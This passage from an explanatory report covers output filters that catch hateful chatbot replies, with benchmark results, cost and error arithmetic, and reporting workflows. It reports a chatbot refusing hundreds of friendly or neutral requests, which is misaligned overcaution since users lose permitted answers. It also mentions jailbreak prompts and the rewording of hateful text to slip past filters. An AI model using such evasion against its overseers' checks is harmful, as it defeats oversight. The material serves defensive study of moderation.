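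To fix this, Badhe and Tiwari give the model a short list of more specific rules, with exceptions before violations. The first rule might allow a text that quotes a slogan in order to reject it, unless the writer goes on to endorse it. The model considers the rule against calling Orrinites dishonest only if no exception applies. Without this order, both rules could match the history lesson about the slogan, and the result would be unpredictable. Badhe and Tiwari derived their rules from a few hundred labelled examples. In their tests, the rules reduced wrong flags on texts about particular groups by up to 24.1 percentage points.

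When a policy is long, the operator can have software look up the relevant parts. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that does this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model. The software splits the policy into passages, searches for those closest to the text under review, ranks them, and passes the best ones to the model. The model then returns a verdict, the type of hate, its target and an explanation. The policy also contains examples and borderline cases, so the search may find a worked case similar to the new one.

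Willats and colleagues showed that they could change whom the filter protected by editing the policy. When they added homeless people, Trump voters and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters), the filter recognised attacks on these groups almost as well as attacks on the usual ones. Removing a group also worked, but after they took furries off the list, the share of hateful texts about Trump voters that the filter caught fell from 94% to 86%. They suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused the drop. An operator therefore needs to test the whole filter again after even a small edit. Retrieval also adds cost and delay, and it fails if the search misses the right passage or the policy has no rule for the case.

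### Cascades

Running a compute-intensive model on every reply is wasteful when nearly all replies are harmless. In a cascade, a filter that needs less computation checks every text and passes only some to the compute-intensive model. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out texts that touch on the subject, which a reasoning model then reviews.

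*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of filters for harmful prompts. The cheapest fine-tuned transformer, a modern type of language model, cost 45 times as much per request as a simple word-counting classifier. Suppose an operator uses these two filters to check replies instead, with the classifier checking every reply and sending 5% of them on to the transformer. If a classifier check costs 1 unit, the average cost per reply is 1 + 0.05 × 45 = 3.25 units, compared with 45 for using the transformer alone.

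The saving comes with some loss of recall, because the cascade stops a hateful reply only if both filters flag it. If the first filter flags 95% of hateful replies and the second flags 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

Cascades often fail because the first filter is confident in a wrong answer. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade whose first filter passed only doubtful cases to a better model. On prompts like those in its training data, the first filter handled 80% by itself with little loss of accuracy. On attacks from sources outside that data, it confidently classified 72% as harmless, so the better model never examined them. The same could happen with hateful replies that use new code words.

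Random checks of cleared replies would not help much if hateful replies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one, which the cheap filter has probably already caught. Sending every reply about a sensitive subject for a further check, however harmless it looks, is safer than sending only those the cheap filter marks as uncertain, but it costs more.

### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

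Many chatbots display their replies as they write them. A filter that checks the finished reply can use the whole text, but the user may already have read the hateful part. OpenAI's moderation scores have this limitation when a developer streams the reply, because they arrive only after the full text is available. A filter that checks the text as it is written can stop a reply early, but it has to classify incomplete text.

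One version of Qwen3Guard has the structure of a language model, with an extra component that labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe without processing the earlier ones again. The filter raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look suspicious, which prevents some needless interruptions.

To train the token-by-token version, the Qwen Team had to find where each harmful reply became harmful. The team cut replies off at successive points and had several models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations were harmful, and another model judged the text up to that point already unsafe, the team marked the point as the start of the harm. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the filter raised its first alarm in the sentence that human annotators had marked. On average, the token-by-token version scored about two points lower than the version that judges finished texts.

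The score is lower because context is missing. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Orrinites fouled the well, or so a rival guild claimed for years. Court records show that the guild was lying." The first four words look like an accusation against a religious group, and a filter that acts too early might stop the output there.

Checking sentence by sentence is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back each sentence until a guard model has approved it. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so the user hardly notices the wait. In the paper's simulation, an average reply had 16 pieces and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the chatbot for every check added 576 milliseconds, but letting it keep writing added only 36 milliseconds for most of the writing speeds tested.

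Across five test collections, one filter caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. It also raised an alarm at some point in 7.41% of harmless replies. Such errors add up partly because the filter can make a mistake on each new sentence.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter that scores each partial reply for the harm it is likely to lead to. Such a filter could stop a reply before the worst sentence appears, but it might also block one that would have turned out harmless.

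A bot on a social network publishes each post all at once, so the operator can wait for the full text and give a slower, more accurate model several seconds to check it. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning tool asynchronously, so the user need not wait for the result and the company can intervene later. For a public bot, intervening later would mean deleting the post after it was published.

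### What happens after an alarm

A filter's verdict has no effect until the operator's software acts on it. The main options are:

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The software replaces the reply with a short notice | Users with harmless questions get no answer |
| Regeneration | The chatbot tries again and the filter checks the new reply | Every attempt is another chance for hatred to get through |
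| Rewriting | A model removes or rephrases the hateful part | The same hostile claim may survive in politer words |
| Human review | A person decides before anything appears | It is slow, and most of the work goes on false alarms |
| No post | The bot stays silent | Nobody learns why, including people who asked a fair question |

Generating a new reply each time the filter blocks one increases the chance that a hateful reply will be published. Suppose that a hostile thread leads a bot to write something hateful in 90% of its attempts, and that the filter catches 85% of hateful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. With a single attempt, the chance of publishing a hateful reply is 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%. If the software allows up to three attempts and publishes the first reply that passes, the chance rises to about 32%, assuming that the filter's mistakes on different attempts are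 independent. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does changing the instructions before each new one.

OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. A filter can flag even a refusal that discusses the harmful content, so it might block a chatbot's explanation of why it won't repeat a slogan about Orrinites. OpenAI suggests blocking flagged text, sending it for review, or taking action against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged content.

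Developers also have to plan for filter failures. OpenAI's tool can return an error instead of scores. Software that treats an error as approval would publish unchecked replies during an outage, so it is safer for a public bot to post nothing when the filter fails.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are hateful. Its filter catches 85% of the hateful replies (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

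- Of the 100 hateful replies, it catches 85 and misses 15.
- Of the 999,900 harmless replies, it flags 9,999.
- It raises 10,084 alarms in total, of which 85 are correct. Precision is 85/10,084, or about 0.8%.

More than 99% of the filter's alarms are therefore false, even though it correctly passes 99% of harmless replies. Human reviewers who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to find the 85 hateful replies.

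Precision depends heavily on how common hateful replies are. If a faulty update, like the one at xAI, made 100,000 of the next million replies hateful, the same filter would catch 85,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 harmless ones, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct. The share of replies that trigger an alarm would jump from 1% to 9.4%. A sudden increase in alarms is good evidence that something has broken, even when a single alarm is weak evidence of hate speech. The operator can set the software to suspend the bot when such an increase occurs. Without that automatic suspension, 15,000 hateful replies would still get through.

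The operator can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. The middle column below repeats the example of 100 hateful replies in a million, and the other two columns use invented but plausible rates for the same filter.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
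| Hateful, blocked | 95 | 85 | 60 |
| Hateful, let through | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Harmless, blocked | 49,995 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11% |

As the threshold is lowered, the filter blocks more harmless replies for each additional hateful reply it stops. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 25 more hateful replies and blocks 9,499 more harmless ones, or about 380 for each hateful reply stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops only ten more hateful replies and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones for each.

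Even 380 blocked harmless replies may be too many for a private assistant, whose users need the answers for their own work. A harmless reply blocked on a public bot is often only a joke or a quick fact-check, so the bot's operator can reasonably accept the middle threshold, and perhaps the low one for accounts with very large audiences.

But false positives are spread unevenly. Suppose that 2% of the million replies are harmless ones about minorities, and that half of the 9,999 false positives are among them. The bot would then block about a quarter of its harmless replies about minorities, but only 1% of its harmless replies overall. Orrinites who asked about their own festivals would often get no answer.

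## How well do filters recognise hatred written by a chatbot?

Output filters recognise most of the crude hatred that chatbots write, but they miss most hostility that is phrased as a reasonable argument. In the most detailed tests, they also wrongly flagged 11% to 33% of harmless texts about particular groups. A filter's score depends heavily on which model wrote the test texts and how many of them are hateful, and filters often disagree about the same sentence. Nearly all the evidence is in English.

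### The HateBench studies

Most hate speech classifiers were trained on posts written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also work on chatbots' output. The researchers had six language models write about 34 groups, defined by traits such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Three of the prompts were hostile ("Say something toxic about" the group) and three were friendly or neutral. The researchers sent each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to stop a model from refusing. At least two of the researchers labelled each of the 11,016 replies. After removing the refusals, they had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

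Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They ran the filters again on the old texts and also generated 16,524 new replies, using the same six models and three more recent ones. They had too many replies to label by hand, so they used another language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge. Its labels matched the human labels on 86.4% of the old texts and on 87.6% of 900 new replies that the researchers checked. On the old texts, it more often called harmless texts hateful (748 texts) than hateful texts harmless (270).

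The table shows the F1 scores from both studies. Shen and colleagues averaged F1 over hateful and harmless texts, while Becker and colleagues' scores cover only the hateful texts, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The last column is calculated from Becker and colleagues' precision and recall.

| Filter | F1 on old texts (Shen) | F1 on old texts (Becker) | F1 on new texts (Becker) | Harmless old texts wrongly flagged |
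|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | not tested | 0.838 | 0.891 | 16% |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 11% |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 23% |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 19% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 30% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.809 | 31% |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 33% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 32% |

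On the old texts, omni-moderation caught 85% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. TweetHate, a free classifier trained on labelled tweets, did about as well. On the new texts, omni-moderation was clearly ahead, but Becker and colleagues think this is partly because OpenAI made both the filter and the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes. The judge's labels also differ from people's on about one text in eight, so differences of one or two points in that column mean little.

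The test conditions favoured the filters. Becker and colleagues gave each filter the threshold that produced its best F1 on the test data, which an operator cannot know in advance. The prompts were also simple, and a model told to say something toxic about a group tends to produce a blunt insult. Shen and colleagues call this the best case for the filters. They also ran the filters on posts by people, and the scores were lower. OpenAI's older moderation model scored 0.852 on the chatbots' texts and 0.632 on the human ones. Grok's hateful posts may have resembled the human texts more than the chatbots' texts, because by xAI's account Grok was copying the tone of the threads it replied to.

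Both studies also found that people who deliberately reword hateful text can usually get it past these filters.

### Newer OpenAI models wrote no hateful text

The chatbots in the replication differed far more than the filters did. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts and refused only six times. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, both from 2025, produced none. GPT-4 also produced none, although it had produced 321 in Shen and colleagues' study. GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 to 455 because only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on it.

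These models refused many requests. GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 of its 1,836 prompts, although only 918 of the prompts asked for something hostile, so it must have refused at least 603 friendly or neutral requests. Most of these were probably inside jailbreak prompts, which told the model to insult people. Only 306 of the friendly or neutral requests had no jailbreak, and GPT-5-nano gave 315 harmless answers, so it may have answered nearly all of those 306 requests and refused nearly everything else.

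Finding no hateful replies among 1,836 does not rule out failures. If every reply had the same independent 0.16% chance of being hateful, a sample of that size would contain no hateful replies about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million replies would include about 1,600 hateful ones. The real rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because few users ask for hatred. But the test used two jailbreak prompts that were already public, and OpenAI had had time to block them. It did not include anything like the faulty system prompt that preceded Grok's posts.

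The refusals also make filters harder to test, because all the hateful text in these studies comes from older models or ones with weak safety training. An operator most needs a filter when a capable chatbot that usually refuses produces hateful text anyway, and the studies contain almost no examples of such text.

### Why scores fall on GPT-4's text

On the old texts, omni-moderation had an F1 score of 0.941 for GPT-3.5 and 0.658 for GPT-4. GPT-4's texts may be harder to judge, but the score could also be lower because a smaller share of them were hateful, since F1 depends on that share. The table compares the filter with a hypothetical one that flags every text.

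| Model that wrote the texts | Share hateful | F1 of omni-moderation | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.941 | 0.836 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.928 | 0.762 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.675 | 0.623 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.801 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.658 | 0.469 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.614 | 0.430 |

A filter that flagged every text would score 0.836 on GPT-3.5's texts because so many of them are hateful. Much of the difference in scores between the models therefore comes from how many of their texts are hateful rather than how hard those texts are to classify.

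It is possible to work out how much. Let H be the number of hateful texts, N the number of harmless ones, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then:

F1 = 2rH / (H + rH + fN)

GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 hateful texts and 422 harmless ones, while GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful texts and 726 harmless ones. The filter's F1 score was 0.941 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.658 on GPT-4's. The smaller share of hateful texts can explain up to about three quarters of this drop, so GPT-4's texts must also have been harder to classify. The score of 0.941 is compatible with a recall of 89% and no false positives, with a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 32%, or with anything on the line between. If the filter had kept the same recall and false-positive rate on GPT-4's texts, F1 would have fallen to 0.81 with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 18%, for example, and to 0.73 in the worst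 case.

Shen and colleagues report that Perspective passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. These percentages do not depend on how many hateful texts there were. They also found swear words in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. One GPT-4 text used several obscenities to praise women's multitasking, and OpenAI's filter flagged it as hateful.

But both jailbreak prompts instructed the model to swear in every sentence, and GPT-4 apparently did so even when praising people. Few ordinary replies look like that, so the result is weak evidence that filters do worse on better models in general. Becker and colleagues write that filters perform worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5", but the GPT-5 model they tested wrote nothing hateful, so they could not measure whether filters would catch its hatred.

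The low score for Baichuan2 is also suspicious. On the same texts, OpenAI's older filter scored 0.899 in the first study and 0.673 in the replication. The different ways of averaging F1 cannot produce such a large gap, and Becker and colleagues don't explain it.

### Hatred phrased as an argument

A chatbot might write: "A town has a duty to protect its water. Since the Orrinites settled upstream, three of our wells have gone bad." Neither sentence contains an insult or a demand, but together they imply that the Orrinites should go.

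In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built a test from arguments like this. They had a language model extract the hostile conclusion and the group it concerned from real hateful posts. Their software then generated a widely shared value and a claim about the group that would support that conclusion. Only the value and the claim appear in the finished text. They made 4,745 of these arguments about 28 groups, along with two vaguer versions of each. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the other is a social media post that hints at the hostility while using disclaimers to mask it.

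They ran 12 systems on these texts and on the original posts. The table gives the percentage that each system identified as hateful, with the average of all 12 in the first row. The last row shows how often human annotators agreed, in a sample of 500 cases, that a reader could infer a hostile view from the text.

| | Original posts | Arguments | Coded group name | Hints and disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
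| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| HateRoBERTa, a conventional classifier | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Human annotators | not tested | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The conventional classifiers almost stopped working, as one would expect if they rely on hostile words. The guard models were not reliably better. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 missed more than 99% of the vaguest texts. Qwen3Guard caught a larger share of the texts with coded group names than of the openly hateful posts, which suggests that its verdicts depend on something other than how hostile a text is.

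Annotators judged about a third of the vaguest texts not hateful, so a filter that agreed with them perfectly would score 64% on those texts. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is not far below that. The gap is harder to excuse for the plain arguments, because annotators judged 85% of them hateful and the average system caught less than half.

Su and colleagues gave three small language models the missing step in the argument, such as the premise that the group harms the community. With that step supplied, Qwen3-4B caught 92.4% of the vaguest texts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out what the text implies. The experiment only partly supports this, because a sentence saying that Orrinites harm the community is itself hostile, and a filter might flag it without following the argument. Having a model reason before it answers did not solve the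 problem either. GPT-OSS-20B, which does so, caught 10.7% of the vaguest texts, while the smaller Gemma3-4B caught 42.0%.

The test's main results include no harmless texts, so they measure only what a filter misses, and a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. An operator who tried to block every argument of this kind would also block legitimate ones. For example, a complaint that a farm owned by Orrinites has polluted the well might be true. The systems did worst on politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate about policy.

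### Filters disagree with each other

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same 1.3 million sentences. They built them from templates that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to action. Changing one part at a time let them see how a system's score for the same insult varied with its target. They also wrote friendly and neutral sentences.

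The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the French company Mistral's moderation tool. For attacks on Christians, Mistral's tool averaged 0.970 and Perspective 0.588. For attacks on "woke people", the scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. The systems agreed most about racial and homophobic slurs. In general, they scored attacks on people's race, gender or sexual orientation higher than attacks on their education or interests, as a policy limited to protected traits would require.

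These gaps overstate how often an operator would get a different decision, because the systems flag texts at different scores. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's tool flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. OpenAI's tool would flag a text that scored 0.5 in both, but Mistral's would not. Both would flag a text that scored 0.45 in OpenAI's tool and 0.9 in Mistral's. The thresholds of the general-purpose language models in the study were not constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, classified sentences about some groups as hateful at lower scores than sentences about others.

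The systems disagreed most about praise for hateful groups. Mistral's tool gave scores above 0.99 to friendly sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. For friendly sentences about Nazis, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.937. Fasching and Lelkes treat high scores for such sentences as false positives because the sentences contain no attack, but for the operator of a public bot they could be correct. Grok's most notorious posts praised Hitler, and a filter that checks mainly for negative statements about a protected group might have let the simplest of them through.

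The systems also scored sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" very differently. For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's tool ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of the surrounding words, whereas OpenAI's tool gave more weight to the friendly sentiment.

Real hate speech is less regular than these templates, and the models date from 2024. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) attribute differences in how language models judge hate speech to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety alignment in isolation. Fasching and Lelkes's study also leaves open how well filters recognise incitement. Their templates included calls to action, but they are still investigating whether these change the results, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's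 *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*.

An operator who switches filters should therefore expect different replies to be blocked, even if the two filters have similar overall scores. An operator who runs several filters together would still have to decide which one to follow when they disagree.

### Harmless text that filters block

Blocking a harmless reply about a minority is as much an error as publishing a hateful one. Shen and colleagues found signs of the shortcut described earlier, in which a group's name alone raises a filter's score. They replaced the words of a text one at a time and measured how much each replacement changed the score. In all three filters they examined (Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's), "gay" had more influence than any other word, including "inferior" and "disgusting". "Lesbian", "whites" and "Asians" also ranked high.

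In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so its precision for text about gay people was about 15%. All but one of the filters had the same problem. One harmless text that filters flagged began, "Gay people are awesome".

That count adds up to 595 flagged texts, but the two collections contain only 536 texts about gay people, 222 in the old one and 314 in the new. Becker and colleagues do not explain the difference. The problem also disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results, and they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often Perspective errs in normal use, but it shows how easily a change of threshold can silence one group in particular.

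Thresholds also help explain the high false-positive rates in the first table. Nearly half of those texts were hateful, and a fairly low threshold gives the best F1 on such a mixture. An operator who copied these thresholds would block a lot of harmless text in real use. In the earlier example of a million replies, omni-moderation's 16% false-positive rate would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to about 160,000, although most ordinary replies do not mention a protected group and would be easier to judge.

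Filters do better on simple praise. In Fasching and Lelkes' tests, most systems gave friendly sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's tool gave them about 0.1. Filters seem to make more errors when harmless text contains, for example, swear words or informal language. Fasching and Lelkes cite earlier research that found classifiers penalising African American English. A filter could therefore allow every polite sentence about a group in a test and still block harmless text written the way its members write.

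An overall score hides differences between groups, so an operator needs the recall and false-positive rate for each group, measured at the threshold the filter will use. If one group's false-positive rate is unusually high, adding training examples or policy exceptions for that group is a better remedy than raising the threshold for everyone.

### The Anti-Defamation League's tests of chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tests the chatbots themselves. It published its first large study in March 2025 (Swindle, 2025, *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns*). According to the ADL's *Generating Hate*, researchers asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 8,600 times each how far they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel, and collected 34,400 answers. Llama showed the most bias on average,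 while GPT and Claude showed the most bias against Israel.

Asking a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a statement makes its answers easy to compare, but such an answer is not hate speech, so an output filter would have nothing to block. The answer may still reveal an association that could come out in a longer text.

A second study used more natural conversations. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. They included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images. People and AI systems scored the answers in three categories: anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. In one test, researchers asked for a summary of an article that denied the Holocaust and for talking points to support it. A model scored higher if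 it refused and explained why, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*, which also lists the scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, in which some supplied arguments for hateful theories without objection. This suggests the 2025 study, which used only ratings, may have missed the most serious failures. Some models also wrote openly antisemitic lines for a character in a video script.

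The ADL's tests began a month after xAI had announced its ban on hate speech, but Grok's low score does not show that the ban failed. xAI promised to stop hate speech before Grok posted it on X, whereas the ADL scored how well models recognised and rebutted hateful ideas. A chatbot that summarised a conspiracy theory without comment would lose points even if it wrote nothing that a hate speech filter should block.

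The main objection is to the ADL's criteria. Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026) reports that American Jews and others are divided over when harsh criticism of Israel or Zionism is antisemitic, and that some critics find the ADL's criteria too broad. Those critics were discussing the ADL's count of antisemitic incidents, but the same question arises here because both chatbot studies have categories for Israel or Zionism. A reader who rejects those categories can still use the anti-Jewish results, which cover topics such as Holocaust denial and the claim that Jews control the banks, but the overall score combines both sets of results.

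The two studies also cannot show whether chatbots improved. The first found strong anti-Israel bias in Claude, and the second described Claude's handling of anti-Zionist theories as exceptional. Anthropic may have improved the model in between, but the ADL also changed its questions and scoring.

### Languages other than English

HateBench, SoftHateBench and the study by Fasching and Lelkes all used English, so their scores are weak evidence of how filters would perform on a bot that answers in the language of whoever tags it. Filters may do worse in other languages. Fasching and Lelkes cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT was poor at detecting hate speech in English and worse in other languages. Becker and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test in Southeast Asian languages that found persistent failures with slang and implicit hatred. They also mention progress, including PolyGuard, a moderation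 tool for 17 languages.

During the war with Iran in March 2026, the ADL tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian, using eight prompts and collecting 800 responses (ADL, 2026). All four were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian. According to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, the English answers usually rejected antisemitic premises outright, while the Persian ones often avoided the question or partly accepted the premises.

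One prompt used a derogatory Persian term to ask whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini replied in Persian with general remarks about how analysts study states, and did not mention that the word was an insult. This is a clear failure to recognise hateful language. Other prompts were more political, such as whether Iran spreads antisemitism, and their results depend partly on what the ADL considers a good answer. Eight prompts are also too few to measure the size of the gap.

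The Persian answers were mostly evasive rather than hateful, so a filter would have been right to pass them. But a guard model built from the same underlying model as the chatbot would probably miss the Persian insults that the chatbot misses.

### What developers' own scores can show

Developers often publish a new model's safety results in a document called a system card. For hateful content, they typically report the percentage of test prompts that the model answered acceptably. This percentage describes the chatbot's refusals, so an operator can't use it to work out how many hateful replies an output filter would catch.

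Such a percentage also depends on how the developer looked for hateful answers. OpenAI measured GPT-4's toxicity before launch with its own moderation tool, as Shen and colleagues note, so any hatred the tool missed would have counted as safe. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 test answers contain hostile arguments like those in SoftHateBench, and the developer's filter catches 43.5% of them, the average in that study. The developer would find about 44 and report that 99.6% of answers were safe, when the true figure was 99.0%.

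The scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts with the same grader, where a sudden drop is a good warning. Comparing companies' scores is much less reliable, because each company chooses its own prompts and definition of hate. Even a perfect score would apply only to the model under the instructions used in the test. Grok's operator changed the bot's instructions after its release, so a pre-release test could not have covered that change.

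## How does a user's report become a better filter?

A user's report gives the operator one example of a failure. To improve the filter, staff must work out what the reply meant, why the chatbot wrote it and why the filter passed it. They then need enough similar texts to correct the filter without making it block harmless ones. Meta and OpenAI both improved their filters greatly by training them on labelled text from real use. A newer method, LiSA, improved a guard model using reports alone, though only in simulations. The large developers disclose very little about how they use reports to change their filters.

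### From complaint to usable report

Suppose someone asks a public chatbot why the water in their town tastes bad, and the bot replies, "Ask the lamp people. Wells go bad wherever they settle." "Lamp people" is a new insult for Orrinites, who hang lamps outside their temples. The output filter scores the reply 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.5, so the software posts it. An Orrinite reader then reports the reply as "hateful".

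On its own, the reply could be a complaint about a lighting company. The operator's software should therefore save the context along with the report:

- the question, the thread and the full reply
- the versions of the chatbot, the system prompt and the filter
- the filter's score and threshold
- any web pages or user profiles that the chatbot received
- the time, language and country, and whether the reply was public

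A screenshot contains almost none of the details developers need, and reporting forms often fail to ask for them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI. Developers told the researchers which details they need: the model, its version, the product the user reached it through and the user's location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. An operator's own report button can fill in these details automatically.

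Staff then decide which reports to handle first. A call for violence that is still spreading in public comes before an insult in a private chat. Staff also merge duplicates, because 400 complaints about one post are evidence of only a single failure. Fifty complaints about fifty different posts that all say "lamp people" are better evidence of a gap in the filter. Staff can delete a reported post at once, but the filter will still let similar posts through.

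Chatbots vary their answers, so staff also run the same input many times. If 46 of 200 attempts blame the Orrinites, the fault is common. Even if none do, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends including such a frequency in any report about a chatbot's output.

### Labelling the reply

The report records only that somebody objected. A trained labeller has to decide whether the reply broke the operator's policy. OpenAI's labelling scheme, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, divides text about groups into four classes:

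- threats and calls for violence
- derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements
- neutral statements about a group
- hate speech in context, such as a quotation in a commentary

The filter should catch the first two classes and pass the others. The reply about the lamp people counts as a derogatory stereotype, while a news article that quotes it to explain the insult counts as hate speech in context. Markov and colleagues found that narrow classes like these reduce disagreement among labellers.

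Even trained annotators with a written policy often disagree about what is hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues found with Twitter posts, and this limits how good a filter can become. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test replies are truly hateful, and that labellers miss 10 of them and mark 30 harmless replies as hateful. A perfect filter would flag the 100 hateful replies, but only 90 of these would be among the 120 labelled hateful. Its measured precision would therefore be 90%, its recall 75% and its F1 score 0.82. Staff could not see any improvement beyond that point, and a filter trained on the same labels would learn some of the mistakes.

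Overall agreement between labellers, like accuracy, means little when nearly all texts are harmless. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the filter had scored above 50%, and calculated F1 from these. OpenAI also split its training data in half, trained a filter on each half and used each filter to score the half it had not been trained on. Staff audited a sample of the texts where filter and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, labellers reviewed all the disputed texts again.

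How to resolve a disagreement also depends on its cause. A labeller who has never heard the phrase "lamp people" needs background information. If two labellers understand the phrase but the policy doesn't cover coded names, adding more labellers won't settle the question, and the policy's owner has to decide. OpenAI held regular sessions on such borderline cases and added examples to its instructions afterwards.

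### Finding the cause

The chatbot wrote the reply and the filter passed it, so at least two things went wrong. Staff can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, as xAI did when it looked for the faulty instructions in Grok's prompt. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Run the filter on the reply again | The score is still 0.08 | The filter was working but missed the text |
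| Replace "lamp people" with "Orrinites" | The score rises to 0.91 | The filter has not learned the new insult |
| Remove an instruction to match users' tone | Accusations fall from 46 to 9 in 200 attempts | The system prompt is a major cause |
| Remove a forum page found by web search | Accusations fall from 46 to 41 | The retrieved text matters little, if at all |
| Use the previous version of the chatbot | 44 accusations | The latest retraining is probably not to blame |

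Removing the instruction would make these replies rarer, but another thread could still lead the chatbot to repeat the insult, so the filter also needs to be fixed.

### Why blocking the reported sentence barely helps

The quickest repair is to add the reported sentence to a list of forbidden text, but this blocks only that wording, and a chatbot rarely writes the same sentence twice. For example, a sentence that combines one of five openings, one of four names for the group and one of ten accusations has 200 possible versions, and the list would block one of them.

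A useful repair has to cover the idea behind the reported sentence. Staff can search past replies for "lamp people" and for similar meanings, then write more versions with different accusations, spellings and degrees of hostility. People should check the labels on these examples too. When OpenAI added a large number of machine-written examples without checking each one, its filter got worse.

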